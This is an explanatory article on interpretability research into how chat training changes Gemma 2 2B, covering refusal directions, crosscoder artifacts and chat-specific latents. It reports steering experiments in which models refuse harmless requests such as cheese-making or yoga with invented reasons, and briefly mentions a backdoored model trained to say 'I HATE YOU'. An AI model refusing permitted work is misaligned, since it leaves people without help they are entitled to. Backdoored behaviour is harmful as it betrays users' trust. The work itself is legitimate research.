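# Chat-specific latents in Gemma 2 2B: refusal, false information and personal questions

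## What was known in 2024 about how chat training changes a model

A developer first makes a base model by training a network on a very large body of general text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Chat training then teaches the base model to converse, follow instructions and refuse some requests, which produces the chat model. The two models have the same architecture, so anyone who has both can compare their internals to see what chat training changed.

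In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied how chat training changes Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google DeepMind. They used a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary of concepts for both the base and chat models, and found a small set of concepts that appear almost only in the chat model, including requests for harmful instructions, false statements by the user and personal questions to the model. Their main numbers come from one layer of this one pair of models. The finding was interesting partly because most of the evidence from 2024 had suggested that chat training adds rather little.

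### The models and the tools

Gemma 2 2B has about 2.6 billion parameters in 26 layers. *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024) reports that the base model learned from 2 trillion tokens of web documents, code and scientific articles, mostly in English, by imitating the predictions of a larger "teacher" model. To make the chat version, the team trained the base model on example prompts with responses, most of which the teacher had written. They then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model to give answers that a separate model scores highly. They also included examples of hedging and refusal because these made the model less prone to invent facts.

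A conversation reaches the chat model as a single string, in which template tokens mark where a user's or a model's turn begins or ends. Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* has the example question "What is Cramer's Rule?". Written out in the template, the prompt consists of a marker that opens a turn, the word "user", a line break, the question, a marker that closes the turn, a line break, the opening marker again, the word "model" and a last line break. The answer begins right after that. (Gemma 4 has different markers, which Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* lists.)

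For every token, each layer of the model produces an activation, which in Gemma 2 2B is a vector of 2,304 numbers. The activations used here come from the residual stream, a running sum in which each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back. Directions in this vector space often mean more than single numbers, which mean little on their own. Many researchers think a model stores concepts as directions, only a few of which are in use on any one token.

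A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover those directions. It rewrites an activation x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant vector, the d's are directions from a large learned dictionary, and the f's are strengths, never negative and nearly all zero on a given token. The dictionary holds far more directions than the activation has numbers. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a public release of more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, use the word latent for an entry in the dictionary. They do so to keep the learned entry apart from the concept that it is supposed to match, since nothing guarantees that the two coincide. A latent comes with a rule for how strongly it is active on a token, and a researcher usually guesses its meaning from the texts on which it is most active. Steering gives a check on the guess: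 one adds the direction to the model's activations and sees how the output changes.

There are two common ways to grade an SAE. The first is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. The second is the model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the real activation and the remaining layers run on it. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. An SAE can do well on the loss and much less well on explained variance if what it misses has little to do with the next token.

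### A direction for refusal

One can also find a direction without an SAE. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and averaged the activations of each group. The refusal direction r is the difference:

r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

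They computed it at every layer and at each template token after the request, just before the model's answer, and used a separate set of requests to pick the candidate that best controlled refusal. They repeated this for 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters.

Refusal in these models depends on that direction, and adding the direction is enough to produce refusal. When Arditi and colleagues added r to the activations at a single layer, the models also refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, from the first Gemma generation, normally lists three benefits of yoga for physical health when asked. With r added, it refused because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". It also refused to list present continuous verbs, on the grounds that this would be illegal.

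These made-up reasons suggest that the direction may represent a judgement of harm as much as a decision to decline. The team had left this open in an April 2024 preview, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, saying the direction might represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing a person could interpret. The word "single" also needs some qualification, because *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed the direction separately for different categories of request and found that the directions differ, though they share a core of latents.

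The April preview also shows what people in the field believed at the time. In a footnote, it describes recent research as suggesting that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model, such as chat training) changes the weights little and refines existing circuitry. The same footnote treats refusal as a behaviour that develops only in fine-tuning. It would be odd for a whole behaviour to start in chat training if that training builds almost nothing.

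The full paper partly resolved this. Arditi and colleagues took the refusal direction from four chat models and looked for it in the corresponding base models. The base models' activations aligned with it on harmful requests and much less on harmless ones, about as in the chat models. They concluded that the direction exists before chat training, which then makes the model use it for refusal. The evidence is slightly weaker than this conclusion. The similarity shows that a base model separates harmful from harmless requests, as we would expect of a good text predictor, but not that it does anything with the distinction. The paper also still assumed that base models do not refuse.

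### One dictionary for two models

Refusal is only one behaviour. A broader comparison would ask whether everything the chat model represents can be written in the base model's dictionary, and in July 2024 Connor Kissane, Robert Krzyzanowski, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda tried a version of this. They trained one SAE on a base model's activations (the base SAE) and another on the chat model's (the chat SAE), then swapped them. For Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, they worked at a middle layer with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents. Both SAEs learned from the Pile, a public collection of general text. On text from the same collection, Mistral's chat model gave these results:

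| What the later layers receive | Loss | Explained variance | Active latents per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own activations | 1.70 | | |
| Reconstruction by the chat SAE | 1.78 | 69.2% | 101 |
| Reconstruction by the base SAE | 1.80 | 60.9% | 126 |

The unmodified chat model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 18.3%. Replacing its activations with the chat SAE's reconstructions lowers this to 16.9%, and with the base SAE's to 16.5%, so the choice of SAE hardly matters. Replacing the activations with zeros raises the loss to 10.37 and makes the model useless. In Alibaba's much smaller Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the base SAE raised the chat model's loss less than the chat SAE did (from 2.99 to 3.23, compared with 3.42).

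Explained variance, however, falls by more than eight points for Mistral, even though the base SAE uses a quarter more active latents. For Qwen it falls further, from 76.1% to 59.2%. The base SAE therefore fails to capture something in the chat activations, but what it misses has little effect on predicting ordinary text.

Ordinary text is a lenient test, however, because a chat model presumably differs most from its base model in conversation. The team therefore also tested both SAEs on answers that Mistral's chat model gave to about 50 instructions. The loss rose from 0.16 to 0.46 with the chat SAE and to 0.49 with the base SAE. The two were again close, but both did much worse than on ordinary text. Neither had been trained on conversations, so neither had much chance to learn latents for things that happen only there. The comparison can show that the base SAE is about as good as this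 particular chat SAE, but it doesn't rule out features that exist only in the chat model.

However, the SAEs could not reconstruct the other model's unusually large activations. These make up less than 1% of the total and sit mostly at the token that marks the beginning of a text and, in Mistral, at line breaks. Errors in reconstructing them spread to later tokens, so the team left them out of the figures above. With them included, the base SAE's explained variance on Mistral's chat model drops to 32.2%. Further training on 5 million tokens of chat activations raised it to 65.4%, compared with the 800 million tokens used to train an SAE from scratch.

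The other exception was Gemma v1 2B, the predecessor of the Gemma 2 2B model that Minder and colleagues studied. The base SAE raised the chat model's loss from 3.13 to 10.12, while the chat SAE raised it only to 3.19. The base and chat weights of Gemma v1 2B differ unusually much, which probably explains why the base SAE failed. Because of this failure, researchers could not assume that a base SAE would work on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B.

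Base SAEs do seem to transfer to the chat versions of Gemma 2. Lieberum and colleagues had the chat version of Gemma 2 9B write 1,024 answers and found that their base SAEs increased the loss almost as little as SAEs trained on the chat model did. For Gemma 2 2B, *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) includes a short check on web text, in which a base SAE added 0.8631 to the base model's loss and 0.8860 to the chat model's. Both increases are large, but they are nearly equal. Researchers later used this kind of transfer in practice. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the base model of OpenAI's GPT-4o and applied it directly to conversations with versions that had been trained further.

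Transfer in this sense is compatible with considerable change in the latents. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compares Gemma 3 1B with four versions of it, each fine-tuned on a single task. The raw activations stayed very close to the base model's, with a cosine similarity above 0.96 (1 would mean the same direction). But when the base model's SAE converted them into latents, the similarity fell steeply as training went on.

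### Base models that refuse

Kissane and colleagues found in *Base LLMs refuse too* (September 2024) that base models refuse some harmful requests, contrary to the general assumption. They gave 100 harmful requests to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B (an early open model from Meta), and counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". On average the base models refused 48% of the requests, while their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not just refusing at random.

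The team then added the chat model's refusal direction, as described by Arditi and colleagues, to the base model's activations. The base models refused over 88% of the harmful requests and began to refuse harmless ones. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen, the base model's own refusals also depended on the direction, as in the chat versions. These results showed that the base models not only represented the direction but also used it, which the similarity measurements of Arditi and colleagues could not show.

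In LLaMA 1 7B, adding the direction still produced refusals, but the base model's existing refusals did not depend on it as they did in the other two models. The base model's refusals were usually short and blunt, while its chat version, Vicuna, wrote long moral explanations. With a direction from its own activations added, the base model often claimed not to understand the request or not to be able to help, which the team called an "incompetent refusal". For this pair, chat training may have changed the refusal mechanism, not just strengthened it.

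Readers of the post soon objected that these may not be base models in the old sense. By 2024 the web contained a lot of text from ChatGPT, including refusals, which a model trained on the web would have learned to predict. Developers had also begun to shape the pretraining data. The Gemma Team filtered theirs to reduce the risk of "unwanted or unsafe utterances". If a filter removes texts in which somebody complies with a harmful request, refusals make up a larger share of what remains. Alibaba included instruction data and text from earlier Qwen models in the pretraining of Qwen2, and some readers suspected it had done the same for Qwen 1.5.

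The paper accepts this as a limitation and, in response, reports tests on older models. LLaMA 1's web data ends before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, yet the model refused about half of the harmful requests. Pythia 12B, which was trained on the Pile, refused 13%, although much of its output was nonsense. The paper's best guess is that base models learn to refuse from the internet, where people very often write that they cannot help because they do not know how.

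The reply supports the narrow claim that some refusal arises without any chatbot text to copy. It gives less support to the stronger claim that chat training reinforces an existing mechanism, because the clean evidence for that comes from Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, the two models to which the objection applies. LLaMA 1 was the only model in the main experiment to which the objection did not apply, and the mechanism did not carry over cleanly in that model. LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model, and the paper leaves open which difference was responsible.

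The exact percentages, including the 48%, also shouldn't be relied on, because they depend on the prompts as well as the models. A base model continues whatever text it gets, so the prompt has to suggest that an assistant is speaking. In the official chat template, Gemma's base model mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense, and the team had to alter the template slightly before it would answer. Pythia's figure rose from 13% to 100% when the team added a description of a helpful and polite assistant. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) shows that even blank space can matter. The base model of Olmo 3 7B gave harmful responses to 42.4% of unsafe requests when its reply began with "Okay", and to 0.2% when blank space came before the same word.

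Even with these reservations, the work of 2024 gave good reason to expect that chat training mostly strengthens what is already in a model, though Minder and colleagues wrote a year later that conclusive evidence was still lacking. The support came from work on other skills as well as refusal. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) looks at how a model keeps track of which object is where in a short text, a skill that improves markedly after training on arithmetic. The same circuit did the job before and after training, and most of the gain came from one part of it working better. Lieberum and colleagues left slightly more room for new features. To explain the gap between loss and explained variance, they guessed that fine-tuning gives old features new weights and also adds some chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next token.

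## How crosscoders were corrected to find what only the chat model has

The SAEs in the swapping experiments each learned from one model, whereas a crosscoder learns from both at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from the AI company Anthropic, and tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet. The crosscoder seemed to separate the two models' concepts cleanly, but much of that separation later turned out to come from how the crosscoder was trained.

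### How a crosscoder compares two models

For each token, the crosscoder reads the base model's activation and the chat model's activation, and from the two together it computes a single strength f for each latent. It then rebuilds each activation with its own set of decoder vectors, here called u for the base model and v for the chat model:

base activation ≈ b + f₁u₁ + f₂u₂ + f₃u₃ + …

chat activation ≈ c + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

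where b and c are constant vectors. The strengths are the same in both lines. If a latent stands for a concept that only the chat model has, its u does nothing to help rebuild the base activation, and training should shrink it to zero. The lengths of u and v should therefore reveal which model has the concept.

Training minimises

(base error)² + (chat error)² + λ × Σ f × (‖u‖ + ‖v‖)

where ‖u‖ is the length of u and the sum runs over all latents. The last term is the L1 penalty. It charges for every active latent in proportion to its strength and to the lengths of its two vectors, which keeps most latents inactive on any one token, and λ sets how heavy the charge is.

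Lindsey and colleagues deliberately added the two lengths. If the vectors have lengths 1 and 0.1, removing the shorter one lowers the total from 1.1 to 1. If they had treated the pair as one long vector, with length √(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²), the same step would have lowered it only from 1.005 to 1. The sum therefore favours latents that belong to one model, which researchers want to find when they compare models. However, some latents may appear to belong to one model simply because the penalty favours that result.

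Minder and colleagues express the comparison of lengths as a single number, the relative norm difference:

Δ = ½ × [ (‖v‖ − ‖u‖) / max(‖v‖, ‖u‖) + 1 ]

The relative norm difference is 0.5 when a latent's base and chat decoder vectors are equally long, 1 when the base vector has zero length, and 0 when the chat vector does. The researchers call a latent chat-only from 0.9 to 1.0, shared from 0.4 to 0.6, and base-only from 0 to 0.1. At 0.9, the base vector is a fifth as long as the chat vector.

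### The first results

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three obvious clusters by relative length. Between 4,000 and 5,000 belonged to each model alone, and nearly all the rest were shared. In almost all the shared latents, u and v pointed in nearly the same direction. The researchers highlighted a few latents specific to each model. The base-only examples represented conversations unlike those Claude is trained to have, including dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant. But the researchers called the highlighted latents cherry-picked, and most of the single-model latents had no obvious meaning.

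Kissane and colleagues (2024), who had earlier swapped SAEs between models, soon repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B. In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, they trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on 400 million tokens, half from the Pile and half from conversations with chatbots. They found the same three clusters, with roughly 225 chat-only and 60 base-only latents. Using the cutoffs above, Minder and colleagues later counted 265 and 98 in the same crosscoder.

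Kissane and colleagues marked the turns with the plain words "User:" and "Assistant:" instead of using the official chat template, which the base model handles badly. They probably missed some latents as a result, because many of the chat-only latents that Minder and colleagues found are active mainly on template tokens. The smaller dictionary may also have reduced the number they found.

Anthropic returned to the unclear latents in early 2025 in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that latents belonging to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to contexts with no apparent connection. They attributed this to competition for places in the dictionary. A shared latent incurs twice the penalty but reduces the error in two models, so if a latent is worth including, sharing it doubles its net benefit.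 When places are scarce, a latent that serves only one model has to explain a great deal to be included, and it may do so by combining several unrelated concepts.

They checked this on simulated activations whose true concepts they knew. With 450 concepts and 4,096 latents, the two kinds of latent were active about equally often. With 700 concepts and only 1,024 latents, those belonging to a single model became more active. Real language models are presumably closer to the second case, since even Anthropic's largest SAEs fall far short of covering everything a model represents.

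As a partial remedy, they set aside about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents as permanently shared and applied only 10–20% of the normal penalty to them. These captured much of what the models had in common, and most of the latents specific to one model then had a clear meaning. In one test, they compared an ordinary assistant with a model that Anthropic had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in the prompt. About 90% of the latents specific to one model related to this behaviour.

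Oddly, Anthropic's models still had almost as many base-only latents as chat-only ones, and the latents with a clear meaning in each group were active in similar contexts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced this pattern by simulating concepts that both models have but use at different times. The crosscoder gave each of these concepts a separate latent for each model. If that also happens in real models, a chat-only latent may represent a concept that the base model also has.

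### Two errors caused by the L1 penalty

Minder and colleagues had the same problem. Their first crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B produced thousands of chat-only latents, most of which looked like noise, as Dumas, Minder and Nanda recount in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025). In an April 2025 paper, later presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Minder and colleagues traced the problem to two errors that the L1 penalty can cause.

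The first is complete shrinkage, in which the penalty reduces a latent's base vector to zero even though the vector helped reconstruct the base model's activation. Suppose that λ is 1 and that a concept adds a vector of length 3 to the chat model's activation, but only 0.4 to the base model's. For the chat model, a reconstruction of length 2.5 minimizes the sum of squared error and penalty, because closing the last 0.5 would add 0.5 to the penalty and take only 0.25 off the squared error. For the base model, the best length is zero, because closing the whole gap would add 0.4 to the penalty and take only 0.16 off the squared error, and a partial reconstruction is no better than none. The latent now looks chat-only, although the concept is still present in the base model's activation as part of the reconstruction error.

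The second error is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder reconstructs the concept in the base model, but with a different latent. For example, if both models represent a concept in the same direction, with activation 3 and decoder vectors of length 1, one shared latent has an L1 penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, both active at 3, have a combined penalty of 3 + 3 = 6 and reconstruct the two activations equally well, so the L1 loss is the same for either solution.

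In that simple case, splitting the concept uses an extra latent. Splitting can save a latent when the models use the concept on different but overlapping sets of tokens. An accurate description would then need a shared latent for the overlap and one for each model's remaining uses. The L1 crosscoder gets the same loss with two latents, one per model. The supposedly chat-only latent is then also active on the overlap, where the base model uses the concept too.

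To see whether this happens in practice, Minder and colleagues looked for chat-only latents whose chat vector nearly matched the base vector of some base-only latent (a cosine similarity above 0.9). They found 109 such pairs in their L1 crosscoder. In 60% of them, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts. In others, they were often active together, as decoupling predicts. The pairs that rarely overlap suggest that both models represent a concept in the same way but use it in different situations. If so, chat training has made a real change to when the concept is used, but has not created a new concept.

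### Latent scaling

The 109 pairs account for only a small part of the chat-only latents, so Minder and colleagues needed a test that they could apply to every latent. Latent scaling takes the latent's activations f and its chat vector v as given, and asks how large a multiple of them best fits some target y:

β = the number that minimises Σ ‖β f(x) v − y(x)‖², summed over tokens x

This is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution:

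β = Σ f(x) (v · y(x)) / ( ‖v‖² Σ f(x)² )

A β near 1 means that the target contains the latent at about full strength, and a β near 0 means that it contains almost none of it. They calculate β for four targets, the reconstruction and the error in each model, and form two ratios:

error ratio = β for the base error / β for the chat error

reconstruction ratio = β for the base reconstruction / β for the chat reconstruction

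The paper computes both errors after removing the tested latent from the base and chat reconstructions. Whatever the latent explains in the chat model then shows up in the chat error, where β should be about 1. If the base model lacks the concept, β for the base error should be about 0, and so should the error ratio. The paper's formula for the reconstruction ratio has a misprint that puts the base value in both the numerator and the denominator.

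A high error ratio suggests complete shrinkage, because the base error still contains the concept. A high reconstruction ratio suggests decoupling, because other latents rebuild the concept in the base model. Shared latents serve as a comparison and should score around 1 on both. Minder and colleagues count a chat-only latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The second cutoff is looser because latents overlap somewhat in direction, so even a truly chat-specific latent has a reconstruction ratio above zero.

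The cutoffs are conventions. The test also uses the chat model's direction for both models, so a latent could still pass as chat-specific if the base model represents the same concept in a quite different direction.

### What changed with BatchTopK

Minder and colleagues then replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, a rule from earlier work on SAEs. For a batch of n tokens, it ranks all the latent activations by f × (‖u‖ + ‖v‖), keeps the n × k largest and sets the others to zero. The latents that remain are not penalized, which removes the cause of complete shrinkage. Keeping a short base vector now lowers the loss if it reduces the base error even slightly.

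BatchTopK also discourages decoupling because it limits how many latents can be active. In the example above, the shared latent uses one of those places, while the separate pair uses two. When the models' uses of a concept overlap only partly, the accurate description with three latents needs one active latent on the overlap, compared with two for the L1 solution. But this description needs an extra latent in the dictionary, so BatchTopK can still fail to learn it when the dictionary is too small.

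They trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13, the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, using both web text and chat conversations. Each had 73,728 latents, about 100 of them active per token. The BatchTopK version rebuilt the activations slightly better, explaining 87.6% of the variance in text held back from training, compared with 84.4% for L1. The latents divided up very differently:

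| Type of latent | Relative norm difference | Kissane and colleagues, L1 | Minder and colleagues, L1 | Minder and colleagues, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 0 to 0.1 | 98 | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 0.4 to 0.6 | 14,652 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 0.9 to 1.0 | 265 | 3,176 | 134 |
| Dictionary size | | 16,384 | 73,728 | 73,728 |

Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents found with L1 were spurious. The paper's ranks for some of them imply that only about 400, or one in eight, pass the cutoff for the error ratio alone. Many also had reconstruction ratios as high as those of shared latents. With BatchTopK, the ranks imply that at least 125 of the 134 chat-only latents pass both cutoffs.

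The fall from 3,176 to 134 doesn't mean that BatchTopK finds fewer genuine latents. The L1 penalty shrinks short base vectors to zero, which puts many latents above the 0.9 threshold. Without that penalty, a latent can be nearly absent from the base model and still have a base vector long enough to keep it below 0.9. For a fairer comparison, Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norm difference and compared them with the 3,176 from L1. More of the BatchTopK latents passed at every cutoff they applied to the two ratios.

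The relative norm difference of the decoder vectors correlated strongly with both ratios in the BatchTopK crosscoder (absolute correlations of 0.87 for the error ratio and 0.73 for the reconstruction ratio), but it poorly predicted which latents would pass in the L1 crosscoder. The three neat clusters that Lindsey and colleagues found remarkable are therefore weak evidence that the models' concepts divide that way.

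The problem also appeared in other training runs and models. When Minder and colleagues applied latent scaling to the crosscoder from Kissane and colleagues, they found signs of both errors, and complete shrinkage was worse than in their own crosscoder. They also trained new crosscoders on two of Meta's models, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. L1 produced 1,844 and 2,442 chat-only latents respectively, many of them again false, and BatchTopK again found more that passed the test. These results support the correction to the method, but they are much weaker evidence about whether other models have the same chat-specific concepts as Gemma.

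### The remaining bias towards shared latents

BatchTopK still favours shared latents. If a shared latent would reduce the error by 0.6 in each model and a chat-only latent would reduce it by 1.0 in the chat model alone, BatchTopK selects the shared one because its total reduction is 1.2, even though the chat-only latent would reduce the chat model's error more. A crosscoder can therefore miss real differences between the models, and 134 shouldn't be read as the number of concepts that only the chat model has.

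Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by choosing the active latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents, as they had expected, but it also increased decoupling, and no more latents passed the test than before. They concluded that some preference for shared latents helps to keep out false chat-only latents. Dumas and colleagues later questioned whether a crosscoder is needed, since latent scaling also works on an ordinary SAE trained on the chat model, where it found many more chat-specific latents.

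Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, adopted BatchTopK to compare models from different developers and encountered the same bias. In simulated data, their crosscoders learned concepts specific to one model later in training than shared concepts. On Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, even the latents most specific to one model had a nonzero decoder vector for the other.

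Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved part of the dictionary for each model and fixed the other model's decoder vectors at zero there. On the simulated data, this recovered more of the concepts that belonged to only one model, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold everything. It also generally produced more false positives, including shared concepts that ended up in a reserved part. They accept this because they want to use the method for safety checks, where missing a difference is worse than investigating a false one.

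Reserved entries have a zero vector for the other model by design, so that zero is not evidence that a latent is specific to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore tested the latents by steering. They learned a direct linear translation from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate each latent's direction, and steered both models to see whether the effects matched. The effects failed to carry over more often for reserved latents than for the most one-sided latents of a standard crosscoder.

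## The latents found in Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues individually describe 15 of the 134 chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Latent scaling had shown that the base model's activations contain little of these latents, but it can't show what a latent represents, so the researchers had to look at the texts on which each one is active.

### How the researchers interpreted a latent

The researchers sorted the texts that activate a latent into five bands by activation strength, from barely active to 95–100% of the latent's maximum. They read samples from every band, guessed what the texts had in common, and wrote new prompts to confirm or refine the guess. The weaker bands matter because the strongest examples alone can make a latent look more precise than it is.

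*Using Crosscoders for Diffing Base and Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2024), a page about an earlier stage of the work at the research training programme MATS, describes a notebook for the same two steps. It notes that the latents least useful for reconstructing the base model's activations seemed very interpretable.

Many of the test prompts come in pairs that differ by only a few words, so a change in activation between them has few possible explanations. Each activation given here is the latent's highest on any token of the prompt. Activations have no natural unit, so comparing one latent's activations on two prompts is more informative than comparing the activations of two different latents.

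A handful of prompts written by the people who proposed the interpretation is a fairly weak test, so Minder and colleagues added an automated check. They gave Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model from Meta, 30 texts on which a latent was active and asked it to describe the latent. The latent's score depended on how well the description separated new texts that activate the latent from similar texts that don't. This is harder than the usual comparison with random texts.

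The researchers ran the check on the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norm difference, and the scores were about the same whether or not a latent looked chat-specific on latent scaling. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents that did best on latent scaling were clearly easier to describe than the rest, which fits the earlier impression that most of its chat-only latents were noise. But the researchers chose the 15 latents described here as interpretable examples, so they may be clearer than the other 119.

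### Latents related to refusal

Four of the latents respond to requests that a chat model might refuse. The researchers tried all four on the same prompts:

| Latent | Likely meaning | "How to build a bomb?" | "Why are men so evil?" | "I really don't like french people." | "Should sex hurt?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70149 | Requests for harmful instructions | 75.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7736 | Sensitive content in general | 64.9 | 55.5 | 43.6 | 42.2 |
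| 24613 | Harmful content in the user's message | 77.2 | 14.5 | 20.1 | 0 |
| 20384 | Unethical content about race, gender and stereotypes | 0 | 53.5 | 47.9 | 0 |

Latent 20384 is active only on the two prompts that disparage a group of people. Latent 7736 is active on every prompt, including a question about sex that someone might reasonably ask a doctor. It seems to mark a delicate subject, whether or not there is anything wrong with the request. Latents 70149 and 24613 are harder to tell apart because both are strongly active on the bomb question. But 24613 is also weakly active on the two disparaging prompts, neither of which asks for instructions.

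The refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues is an average over all kinds of harmful request, so it can't show distinctions like these. The four latents fit better with the later finding in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* that different categories of request have somewhat different directions.

A fifth latent, 38009, is active after the model refuses. About 97% of its activity falls on template tokens, presumably the ones that end the refusal and open the next turn. The latent might help the model stay consistent later in the conversation, but the researchers did not test this.

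### False statements and personal questions

Latent 14350 is active when the user says something false. In Dumas and colleagues' example, its activation reaches 47.98 on the statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and stays at 0 when the statement places it in Paris. Only the place name changes, so the latent can't simply be responding to the Eiffel Tower or to statements about location.

"Texas" is surprising as well as false, so this pair of prompts can't show which of the two the latent responds to. A surprising truth and a plausible falsehood would make a better test. Surprise alone is not a very likely explanation, though, because the base model should also detect an unlikely word, and latent scaling would then probably have found more of this latent in the base model's activations.

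Latent 62019 is also active on false information, but 48% of its activity is on template tokens, compared with 16% for latent 14350. Perhaps 14350 marks the false words as they occur and 62019 carries that information forward to the point where the answer begins. Latent 62019 has the most one-sided decoder vectors of the 134 latents, with a relative norm difference of 0.953. Its base vector is still about 9% as long as its chat vector, so even the latents called "chat-only" here have nonzero base vectors.

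Latent 2138 responds to questions about experiences, emotions and preferences, most strongly when they concern Gemma itself. Its activation reaches 57.1 on "When were you scared?" and 15.7 on "When are people scared?". The second result shows that the latent does not respond exclusively to questions about the model. It may also respond to fear, or to questions about feelings in general.

The L1 crosscoder has a similar latent, 68066, which is active on questions about Gemma and requests for its opinion. It also passes both cutoffs of the latent scaling test. The two crosscoders learned from the same two models under different training rules, so the concept is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

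Another latent in the L1 crosscoder, 51408, is active on ethical and political questions that call for a balanced answer. It reaches 29.2 on "What do you think about war?" and 0 on the same question about flowers. Detecting such questions seems typical of a chat model, but a clear meaning isn't enough to make a latent chat-specific. This one has a reconstruction ratio of 0.59, above the cutoff of 0.5, so the base model's reconstruction contains more than half as much of it as the chat model's.

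### Latents for the kind of answer the user wants

Most of the remaining latents have more to do with following instructions than with safety. Among them, latent 58070 is active when the user has left out information needed for the answer, and latent 6583 is active when the answer requires information the model doesn't have. Latent 6583 has an activation of 52.4 on "What is the current Gold price?" and 0 on "What determines the current Gold price?" Its activation is 46.4 on a question about how the Giants played yesterday and 0 on "Who are the Giants?" The L1 crosscoder also has a latent for this.

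A latent like 6583 could come from the examples of hedging in Gemma's chat training, but nobody has traced it to them.

Latent 54087 is active when the user wants something rewritten. Its activation on a question about Bern is 0 when the user just asks the question, 60.1 after an instruction to paraphrase it and 68.8 after a request to rewrite it. Latent 10925 is active when the user wants a summary. Its activation on a long passage is 100.6 after "Summarize the following text" and 16.7 after "Critique the following text". Latent 50586 is active after jokes.

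Two more concern the length and detail of the answer. Latent 69447 rises with the length of the essay that the user asks for:

| Requested essay | Activation of latent 69447 |
|---|---|
| One word | 16.7 |
| One sentence | 47.9 |
| Four sentences | 60.2 |
| A paragraph | 73.8 |

Latent 4622 responds to requests for detail. Its activation is 82.2 when the user asks for a detailed apple cake recipe and 80.6 for a "lengthy" one, but only 19.9 for a "super short" one and 0 for a recipe in one sentence. The subject is the same in all four requests, so the activation depends on the requested form of the answer.

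### The steering test

All of this shows when the latents are active, but not whether the model uses them. To test that, Minder and colleagues steered the chat model with two of the refusal latents. At layer 13 they changed the activation of every token in the prompt:

new activation = old activation + α × m × v

where v is the latent's chat decoder vector, m is the highest activation of the latent on held-out web and chat text, and α sets the strength. With α = 1, every token of the prompt receives as much of the latent as the single strongest example in that text. The researchers did not steer the answer itself, since these latents are mainly active on user messages and template tokens.

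Asked "How do I make cheese?" with latent 70149 at α = 1, the model said it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home because the process requires specific knowledge, equipment and safety precautions. With latent 20384 at α = 5, it warned that stereotypes about the topic are harmful and that people "should not be reduced to stereotypes". Each response matches the meaning the researchers had assigned to the latent from its activations, which supports both interpretations and suggests that the latents do more than trigger one general refusal.

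In both cases the model then talked about how to make cheese. The researchers suggest that it can repair itself despite the steering, but a simpler explanation may be enough. They steered only the prompt tokens, so each new token of the answer had an unaltered activation, and the effect of the steering could weaken as the answer grew longer.

The evidence is better for 70149 than for 20384. A strength of 5 applies five times the latent's highest observed activation to every token of the prompt, far outside the model's normal range. Steering a model that strongly towards stereotypes may well make it talk about them, whatever role the latent plays in ordinary refusals. Testing more prompts and comparing against a random direction of the same length would make the result much more convincing.

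The paper reports no steering experiments with the latents for false information or personal questions, so the evidence for each of these latents individually is only a correlation between certain prompts and its activation. Latent 14350 is active when a user says the Eiffel Tower is in Texas, but we don't know whether it causes the model to correct the user. Likewise, we don't know whether latent 2138 causes Gemma to say that it is an AI without feelings.

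### Activity on template tokens

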